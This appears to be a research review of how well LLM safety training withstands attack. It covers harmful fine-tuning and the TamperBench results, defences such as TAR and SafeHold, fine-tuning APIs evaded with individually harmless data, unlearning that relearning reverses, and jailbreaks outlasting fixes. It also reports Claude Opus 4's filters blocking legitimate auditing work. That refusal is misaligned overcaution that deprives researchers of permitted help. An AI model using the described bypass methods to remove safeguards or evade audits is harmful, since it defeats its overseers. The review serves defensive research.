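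Newer training methods push refusal deeper into the answer. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does are mostly punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. Penalising these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers cut the success rate of attacks that begin the answer with four harmful tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Building the penalty into training reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

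Huang and colleagues found that models trained on one fixed refusal template lost their safety faster during later training than models trained on refusals in many styles.

Deeper training may only move the point of failure further into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma model trained with the method Qi and colleagues propose. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, compared with 0% to 1% for the original model. This is a large improvement, but still a poor safeguard.

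Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless answers at this depth. The difference was clearest when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe reading the state at that marker was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data and stopped nearly all harmful answers even after 2,500 tokens. It worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the marker alone, which is further evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. Because the probe is a filter, it protects the model only while the probe is running.

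Circuit breakers act on harmful text anywhere in an answer, so they don't depend on how the answer begins. Latent adversarial training strengthens the refusal itself. Neither method directly trains the model to forget what it knows, so a small change that redirects its internal states, or a stronger refusal signal, could satisfy either loss while the knowledge stays in the weights.

### Do the findings apply to frontier models?

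Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* justified using Llama 2 and Gemma by arguing that their safety training was closest to that of leading commercial models. That argument is now dated. Guo and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for much larger models or for models trained on very different data, and Huang and colleagues are similarly unsure about industrial-scale training.

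Researchers have found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to tiny networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. It resisted short harmful openings better than most, but after 100 tokens of harmful text it refused less than 25% of the time. Inserting the marker raised its refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens. So in at least one frontier model of 2025, refusal was shallow but recognition of harm survived.

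Anthropic has since released several stronger generations of Claude, and its work on training with ethical reasoning shows that some safety training now affects behavior well beyond the training examples. It is unknown whether that training also changes more of the network. Zhang and colleagues could observe only Claude's answers, because probing or patching its internal states requires the weights, which Anthropic doesn't release.

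## How easily does further fine-tuning undo safety training?

In 2023, researchers discovered that fine-tuning a safety-trained language model on a few harmful examples could make it stop refusing. Harmless examples could also weaken refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which traces this history, notes that some harmless examples do more damage than others. In one experiment, 100 harmless examples broke refusals, but only two models were tested. A much broader test now applies the same attacks and measures to every model it covers.

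### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues used their toolkit, TamperBench, to tamper with 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained five of these, all versions of one Llama model, to withstand attacks.

The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens its safety by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data. The last disturbs the model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights.

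A single attempt at tampering may fail only because the attacker chose poor settings, which makes the model look more resistant than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a search of 40 trials for each pair of model and tampering method, 7,560 in all. From each search they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question.

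Without this cap, the search can find models that comply with harmful requests but can no longer answer them competently. Qwen3-8B originally answered 59% of the exam questions correctly. In the trial that raised its harm score most, its exam score fell to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Under the cap, it had to score at least 53%. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether the instructions would work, so a researcher who looked only at that score might wrongly conclude that a dangerous ability had survived the tampering.

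The cap limits the loss of general ability, not of skill in any one dangerous field. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and one coding test usually fell by at least as much. Scores on tests of biology research skills and hazardous knowledge tracked MMLU-Pro scores less closely. The team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a model that scores 45%. The cap allows that model to lose 4.5 points, so chance decided whether some borderline cases stayed within it.

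### Every model failed

For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering pushed the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the cap. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Averaged over all models, the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so attackers don't depend on any one method.

These are final scores, and some models were already fairly harmful before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64 and reached 0.90, so its final score reflects its weak original safeguards as much as the tampering.

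Llama-3-8B comes in a base version and a version that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After malicious tampering, both versions refused 10% of harmful requests on average. The safety-trained version's answers were, if anything, slightly more specific (4.82 against 4.78 out of 5) and more convincing (4.75 against 4.71). Meta's safety training therefore had no measurable effect on how often the tampered model refused, and the instruction training may have slightly improved the harmful answers.

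In the Qwen3 family, the difference was reversed. The finished 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version. It refused slightly more often (15% of the time against 9%), and its harmful answers were slightly lower in quality. Qwen's later training may therefore offer a little protection. The smallest Qwen base model also scored below the 8-billion-parameter base model, mostly because its answers were poorer, as the two refused at similar rates.

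Larger models did no better in shorter tests of 30 trials each. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Hossain and colleagues call these results preliminary. Nothing in them suggests that size alone protects a model, but they tested no model newer than 2025, and the leading open models of 2026 are much larger than 70 billion parameters.

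Work outside TamperBench supports the same conclusion. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that a training method developers normally use to make models safer removed the safety training from all 15 language models the company tested.

### Damage from harmless training

Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of tampering and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Even 0.35 overstates the harm an ordinary developer should expect, because the search kept the most harmful of 40 trials, which a developer wouldn't be looking for. But a developer who tests only whether the model has learned the new task won't notice if their fine-tuning happens to do that much harm.

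The choice of data can matter more than the settings. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models that accept speech on harmless recordings, and jailbreak success rose from single digits to as much as 87%. They had filtered the recordings before training, so this result is also closer to a worst case than to what a typical customer would see.

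A cap on the loss of general ability, like TamperBench's, would have excluded the Llama models in the earlier experiments with 100 harmless examples, but not the Qwen models.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights from the start. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to put it there, and TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is among the best known. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack on the current weights θ, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts θ to reduce that harm:

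minimise average harm(attack(θ)) + λ × loss of ordinary ability

The average runs over the simulated attacks, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Suppose one set of weights has a harm score of 0.05 before an attack and 0.85 after it, while another has 0.10 before and 0.40 after. Ordinary safety training would favour the first set because it measures harm only in the model as released. TAR would favour the second because its harm score after the attack is lower.

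A defence called SEAM aims instead to make attacks self-defeating by training the weights so that changes that make the model more harmful also make it worse at everything else. An attacker who persisted would end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless, the kind that TamperBench's cap excludes.

TAR was the most effective of the five published defences that Hossain and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It lowered the worst-case harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model left out the answer's letter in 22% of its responses. When the researchers graded those responses more leniently, its score rose only to 0.24, so most of the gap came from lost ability.

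A model that answers exam questions this badly would probably give worse answers to harmful requests too, which might explain some of TAR's lower harm score, but not all of it. After malicious tampering, the model with TAR still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so some of its refusals lasted. The size of the benefit also depends on which grader scores the answers. With a second automatic grader, the average harm score after malicious tampering was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without it.

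The other four published defences included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which work on a model's internal states. After malicious tampering, the models with these four defences refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the defences, including Booster, changed the average harm score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. Plain fine-tuning on the data used by one of these two defences did similar damage, so the data may have caused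 more of it than the defence did.

Several of these defences were designed against weaker attackers. The team therefore tried a much shorter attack in which only a small share of the data was harmful, and tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. Under this attack, Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. The version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With tuning, the defences also usually lowered the models' general performance by less. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exam score by 14 percentage points with its original settings and by 8 with the tuned settings.

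Every version of both defences ended with a harm score of at least 0.82 after full-strength harmful fine-tuning. Booster could still be useful when a customer's training set contains a little bad data, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights and sets out to remove the safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers introducing new defences commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other research groups tested the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps.

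In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that defences built against fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM, also fail to varying degrees against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Those attacks can't have taught the models anything new, so any knowledge in the answers was already in the weights.

### Who is in a position to do this?

These attacks need access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which ordinary chatbot users don't have, so a TamperBench score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten harmful requests to a chatbot succeed. Microsoft similarly wrote of its own finding that it was not calling current alignment methods ineffective, and that they meaningfully reduce harmful output in many real deployments.

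This is a good reply for hosted models. Most people never fine-tune anything, and a safeguard that holds against them prevents a lot of harm. The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, where one capable team can remove the safeguards for everybody else. Hossain and colleagues point out that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's developer can rely on its safety training for longer than an open model's developer can, but the same dangerous abilities may reach open models soon afterwards.

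Companies that offer fine-tuning of hosted models are in between. They run the training and decide whether to deploy the result, so they have several chances to intervene.

### Checking the training data

The most obvious precaution is to screen the fine-tuning data. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of both OpenAI's models and open models through its Foundry service. According to the service's documentation (Microsoft, 2026), a training job fails if the system detects harmful content above a set severity, and the customer gets a message naming the categories detected.

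Harmful fine-tuning doesn't require harmful-looking data. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that an attack can consist entirely of examples that are harmless when checked individually. The attack worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and also evaded a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had built, which did catch other attacks. Their argument applies to any defence that checks each training example or each later answer separately.

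The topic of the fine-tuning data is also a poor guide to how much safety training it will undo. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of harmful examples and tested whether it would then write malicious code. The set of general harmful requests did more damage than the two cybersecurity sets. A company worried about malware therefore can't check only programming data.

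### Protecting refusals during training

Since the company runs the training, it can add its own safety objective to whatever the customer submits. Tian and colleagues built such a method, SafeHold, and published it in November 2026. Before training starts, the company picks eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Each training step then minimises

loss on the customer's data + a × change in the first word + b × loss on the full refusal

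The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models' probabilities for the first token of an answer to the eight requests. The third raises the probability of every word in the refusal. The coefficients a and b weight these two terms.

The third term is there because a model can start to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests that a coding model, after harmful fine-tuning, was at least 90% likely to refuse at the start of its answer. It still produced harmful content for 22 of them. This is a problem for any training loss that protects only the first few tokens, and *Safety Offset Learning* notes that one published attack already bypasses such defences.

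The researchers fine-tuned five models on harmful data and tested each on three sets of requests for malicious code. On average, 95% of the requests succeeded without a defence, compared with 23% when the SafeHold defence was used. With five earlier defences, the rate ranged from about 47% to about 94%. Models trained with SafeHold fully refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

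Models protected with SafeHold scored about 10 percentage points higher on a standard programming test than unprotected models that went through the same harmful training. That training had damaged the unprotected models, so the result doesn't show that SafeHold improves on the original model.

A success rate of 23% is still far too high, because a determined attacker can ask again. The rate includes some mild cases, since the researchers counted any answer that engaged with the request as a success, even if the harm wasn't clearly severe. All five models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used openly harmful training data. A company would normally hope to screen out such data before fine-tuning, so how well SafeHold works against disguised data matters more in practice.

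### Testing the finished model

After training, the company can test the model before the customer can use it. Microsoft automatically checks each fine-tuned model for harmful answers before deployment. OpenAI has run similar tests, and they can go wrong. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a model had failed the safety tests although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to stop this from happening again.

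A dangerous model can also pass a standard test, because some attacks train the model to behave normally unless the attacker prompts it in a particular way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an AI agent to detect adversarial fine-tuning. The agent reads the training data, questions the model from before and after fine-tuning, runs tests adapted to what it finds, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

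The agent audited eight attacks from the literature, all of which got past ordinary screening of the data, and five harmless training jobs, 20 times each. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, it correctly flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious ones. A standard test of harmful requests, used alone, flagged 19.4% at the same threshold, and reading the training data alone flagged 23.1%.

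The 1% false positive rate comes from one mistake in 100 audits of harmless jobs, so the true rate could easily be 5%. Those audits also covered only five different jobs. Still, if a company ran 10,000 training jobs and ten were malicious, an agent with these error rates would flag about six of the ten and about 100 harmless ones. People could review those 106 jobs by hand, but they could never review all the false alarms from a filter that reads millions of chats.

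The agent raised some false alarms partly because harmless training jobs had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues say such subtle, unintended damage remains hard to handle. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the filters on the stronger Claude Opus 4 stopped it from working with some of the material.

Accidental damage may be easier to repair than to detect. A few safety examples restored refusals in the experiments with harmless data, and Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a repair that needs no examples at all. It starts from the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones:

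change = fine-tuned weights − original weights

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits each table of changes into separate patterns, each with a strength. Abro and Tahir argue that the strong patterns encode the new task, while the many weak ones are mostly noise that nothing in training would remove. For a square table, they keep only patterns more than about 2.86 times as strong as the median. If the strengths are 10, 6, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the median is 1.2 and the cutoff is about 3.4, so the repaired model keeps only the first two patterns.

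In tests on two small models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks, the repair recovered on average about 81% of the general ability that training had damaged and kept 97% of the performance on the new task. It also restored safety that harmless fine-tuning had weakened, on three separate measures. The method probably wouldn't help against an attacker who fine-tunes a model to be harmful, because the harmful behaviour would then be the task, and the filter would keep it as one of the strong patterns.

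Microsoft recommends that companies adapting a model themselves run safety tests alongside the usual ability tests after every round of fine-tuning. The safety tests require few resources and would detect much of the accidental damage.

### Closing the service

A company can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI closed the platform to organisations that had never used it on May 7, 2026, and to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. Under OpenAI's published timeline, remaining customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on January 14, 2027.

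The timeline gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considered the service unsafe. The closure does remove one way of tampering with a closed model. Customers who still want to train their own version may move to an open-weight model, and if they run it on their own computers, nobody else will screen their data or test the result.

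## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge?

In unlearning, developers train a model further or edit its weights to try to remove its knowledge of one subject, such as how to culture a pathogen, and keep the rest. If this worked, the model would be like one that had never learned the subject, and would have little to reveal even if fine-tuning removed its refusals. In most tests so far, though, a little more training has brought the knowledge back.

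### How the main methods work

Developers collect a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of texts on other subjects. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the usual objective, a weighted sum that training minimises:

loss = a × forget loss + b × retain loss

The simplest method, gradient difference, uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss as the retain loss and its negative as the forget loss. Training therefore makes the model worse at predicting dangerous text while keeping it good at predicting other text.

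The prediction loss, −ln p, has no upper limit, so training that maximizes it can keep damaging the model long after the model has stopped producing the dangerous text. Cutting a token's probability p from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss, and treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer. Leaving out a constant factor, the forget loss is

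−ln σ(−β × log-ratio of the unwanted text)

With β at 0.1, once a text's log-ratio has fallen from 0 to −50, the push on it is about 1/75 as strong as at the start, so training mostly leaves that text alone.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states. It picks a random direction u and trains the model with this loss:

‖h_new − c × u‖² on the forget set + a × ‖h_new − h_old‖² on the retain set

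Here h_old and h_new are the states at one layer before and after training, and c sets how far training pushes the state. When the input is about a dangerous subject, later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question. An adaptive variant scales the push to the size of the original state.

Unlearning can also use a meaningful signal. Dang and colleagues pushed one model's internal states towards a direction associated with truthful answers. Its score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, almost as far as with a random direction, and its scores on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness rose by 6.6 points on average. This fits the view that such methods redirect the model's processing instead of deleting facts.

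### The WMDP test

That test was WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024 together with RMU. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Most unlearning studies use its biology part, which has 1,273 questions, and its cybersecurity part, which has 1,987.

The questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would need. For example, one question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and any gene therapist would know the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

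A model can also score above chance on the test without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that had only learned this trick would beat many unlearned models. A model may therefore score near 25% because unlearning has disrupted how it handles such questions, not because it lacks the facts. O'Brien and colleagues made a stricter version of the test by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

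### Suppressed or removed

Unlearning suppresses knowledge if the model stops showing it but the weights still hold it, and removes it if the model is left with no advantage over one that never learned it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add a middle level, at which the internal traces are weaker but still present. They conclude that none of the three families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they define as making the model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. This standard is strict, and a model that misses it could still be of little use to an attacker.

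Relearning tests whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Researchers train the unlearned model a little further and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns. If they train it on the same facts they test, they may simply be teaching it those facts again. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by making a small Llama model forget facts about celebrities, retraining it on a tenth of those facts and testing it on the rest. Before retraining, the model got none of the forgotten facts right. Afterwards it got 68% right if the unlearning method was gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain set), 53% if it was RMU and 18% if it was NPO. Random guessing scores about 33% on this test, so only the results for gradient ascent and RMU are clear evidence of recovery.

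Yang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by estimating how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. Suppose the neurons that store a fact add 5 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could cut that 5 to zero, or it could leave it alone and train other neurons to contribute −6. The model gives the wrong answer either way, but in the second case any later training that disturbs the inhibiting neurons brings the right answer back. The methods they tested mostly left the stored fact in place and trained other neurons to suppress it.

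Their own method, SSIUU, penalises the growth of inhibiting neurons. It had the lowest recovery in their tests, at 15% on Llama after the same retraining. But both this and NPO's 18% are below the guessing rate, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of which method removed more knowledge.

### What came back in the TRIAGE tests

In the broadest recent comparison, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four models. They then gave 11 of the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models the same short round of training on a small sample of the forget set. The table shows some of these models' scores on WMDP's biology questions, and their scores on general exam questions after unlearning.

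| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | General exam, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Obliviate | 70.0% | 70.7% | 65.9% |

Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the model treated with RMU regained 0.27 in accuracy, and the one treated with RMU's adaptive variant regained 0.30. The second model regained more mainly because it had lost more, since both returned almost to the original model's accuracy. A small sample of documents could hardly have taught either model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

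The last three rows show why resistance to relearning is not enough to establish that unlearning worked. Gradient difference and LoKU+FILA damaged the model so badly that it could not relearn the knowledge, and it did no better than guessing even on general questions. The model treated with Obliviate regained almost no knowledge because Obliviate had not removed any.

Unlearning also hid harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On 100 questions about computer security, the models that unlearning had barely changed got about 80 right, while the RMU model got 58 and the adaptive RMU model got 32. On a smaller set of such questions, both returned to the original model's score after relearning, so unlearning had not removed this knowledge either.

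Results varied widely between models. The RMU settings that halved Llama's biology score barely changed Qwen3-32B's, which went from 82% to 83%. Plain gradient ascent caused a general collapse in Zephyr, yet relearning still raised its accuracy by 0.17. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, deliberately modest amount of relearning, and they expect that further relearning would recover more from every model.

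### A secret in a tiny network

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a network with only about 800,000 weights to recite a secret, then suppressed the secret by editing different parts of the network. When they trained the edited networks on the secret again, it came back in one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited.

This comparison is weak. The paper reports two steps for the unedited network, but doesn't explain why a network that could already recite the secret needed any. It also doesn't report how many steps a network that had never seen the secret would need. A short secret is quick to learn, so fast relearning alone doesn't show that the secret survived unlearning.

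In one test, the edit also kept the secret suppressed through ordinary further training. Rupa and Andy trained the edited network on text from the same domain that never mentioned the secret, and its probability of reciting the secret stayed below 0.3% throughout. However, Yang and colleagues found that harmless training brought back some forgotten facts in larger models.

### Making relearning slower

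If knowledge stays in the weights, a developer can at least try to make it hard to bring back. BECON, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, adds two aims to the unlearning loss. The first is a plateau. At each stage, BECON simulates one small step of training on the forget set and penalises the model if that step would help:

plateau loss = forget-set loss now − forget-set loss after the simulated step

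Here the forget-set loss is the ordinary prediction loss, without the minus sign. If this loss is flat in every direction around the model's current weights, its gradient gives little information about how to change them to relearn the forgotten material.

The second aim concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The steepest curvature limits how large a training step can safely be, and steps of that size make slow progress in directions where the curvature is shallow. In a simple bowl-shaped problem where the steepest curvature is κ times the shallowest, each step shrinks the remaining distance in the shallow direction by a factor of 1 − 1/κ. After 50 steps, 0.5% of that distance is left if κ is 10, and 95% if κ is 1,000. A real network isn't a simple bowl, so this calculation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

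The researchers combined BECON with NPO on Zephyr and measured unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy, on WMDP's biology questions. Before relearning, accuracy was about 26% for both plain NPO and NPO with BECON. Relearning on 60 samples raised plain NPO's accuracy to 63%, close to the 64.5% that Ataee and Triantafillou measured for the original Zephyr. With BECON, accuracy rose only to 36%, so the model regained roughly a quarter of what it had lost.

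BECON helps against a small amount of relearning, but it may not hold up against more. Nguyen and colleagues also used BECON to protect refusals, and they tested that defense against longer attacks. The protected model gave harmful answers to 1% of malicious prompts after 5 passes through the harmful data, 27% after 20 passes, and 53% after 100, about the same as a model defended with TAR. They acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

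### Do outside tests confirm the gains?

The figures for BECON come from the group that invented it, and outsiders have had little time to test it since it was published in November 2026. Earlier methods give some reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a baseline, partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a TAR model gave harmful answers to 43% of prompts after the shortest attack. LoKU+FILA, which its inventors presented as robust unlearning, is one of the methods that wrecked Llama in the TRIAGE tests.

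Outside tests can be unfair too. Ataee and Triantafillou ran each method with one group of settings, and a method's inventors might have found settings that work better on Llama. In a convincing test of BECON, an independent team would tune both the defence and the relearning, and would report the model's general ability next to every score.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues took the more thorough approach of training new models on filtered data. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then return the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document.

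Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

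The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but an owner who has already trained a model would have to repeat the whole training run. The study's longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so it doesn't show whether filtering would withstand a well-funded team, which could go on for far longer. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the study also doesn't show how well filtering works for a much more capable model, which might work out missing facts from related ones.

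### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to show why correct behaviour is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs hardly differed. When they taught both models Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The bilingual model had therefore kept some knowledge of Korean in its weights that comparing outputs had not revealed.

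Rupa and Andy saw something similar in their tiny networks. A network that had memorised secrets stopped reproducing them after it learned to imitate a network that hadn't. But a linear probe on the imitator could still tell memorised text from other text with 92% accuracy, compared with 66% at best on the network it imitated.

An owner usually has no clean teacher to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a network with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This resistance depends on the quality of the teacher. When the models had to forget multiplication and division, RMU left some of the unwanted skill and damaged addition and subtraction. Its student resisted relearning less well.

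Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from partly damaged weights:

starting weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give a new weight of (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.35. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the damaged model to copy the unlearned model. A larger α destroys more of the old knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

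At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. At the same share, patching it this way would cost roughly $290 million to $390 million, far more than a patch normally would. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and unlearning the large model first would add little to their costs.

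UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to sort all of it. Lee and colleagues call this impractical at full scale, though the filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes little compute, which suggests that compute is no longer the main obstacle. Lee and colleagues ran their detailed experiments on models of about 100 million parameters and simple skills such as Korean and arithmetic. They report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, but these results don't establish that the savings would carry over to a frontier model.

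### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A distilled model would probably do the same, since distillation is meant to preserve the ability to read and reason.

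Circuit breakers helped, because filtered models that also had them usually failed to give the right answer even when the supplied text contained it. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a novice, which their questions didn't test. For a hosted model, they suggest that the company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it.

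## Do jailbreaks keep working after a fix?

Unlearning, refusal training and filters usually leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so the right prompt may still draw it out. When a company learns of such a jailbreak, it can train the model or its classifiers to block it. The fix may stop that prompt but not a reworded version. Even if it stops both, attackers may find a different jailbreak within hours.

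Whether an attacker can edit a blocked jailbreak or must find a new one matters because a serious project needs many answers. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers, a new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and the company blocks each one after it has produced ten answers. If every replacement also takes seven hours, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks and 140 hours. If a small edit gets a blocked jailbreak working again in 20 minutes, the total is about 13 hours.

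### The same prompt on a later model

*Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreaks from online communities and tested them on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two versions. On the November 2023 version, about 71% of these prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. That version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was inside an old jailbreak, so it was probably reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than the request. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

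*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) ran a similar test on three versions of GPT-3.5. Handwritten jailbreaks became less effective after the updates, but an automated method that wrote new prompts for each version still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's fixes blocked many old prompts without making new ones hard to find.

Results for newer models are mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, tried the same attack methods on older Qwen and Mistral models and on the newer o1-mini and Claude 3.7. One method's success rate dropped from over 90% on both older models to zero on both newer ones. Another method's rate fell less, from 82% and 85% on the older models to 69% and 80% on the newer ones. These models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any particular fix.

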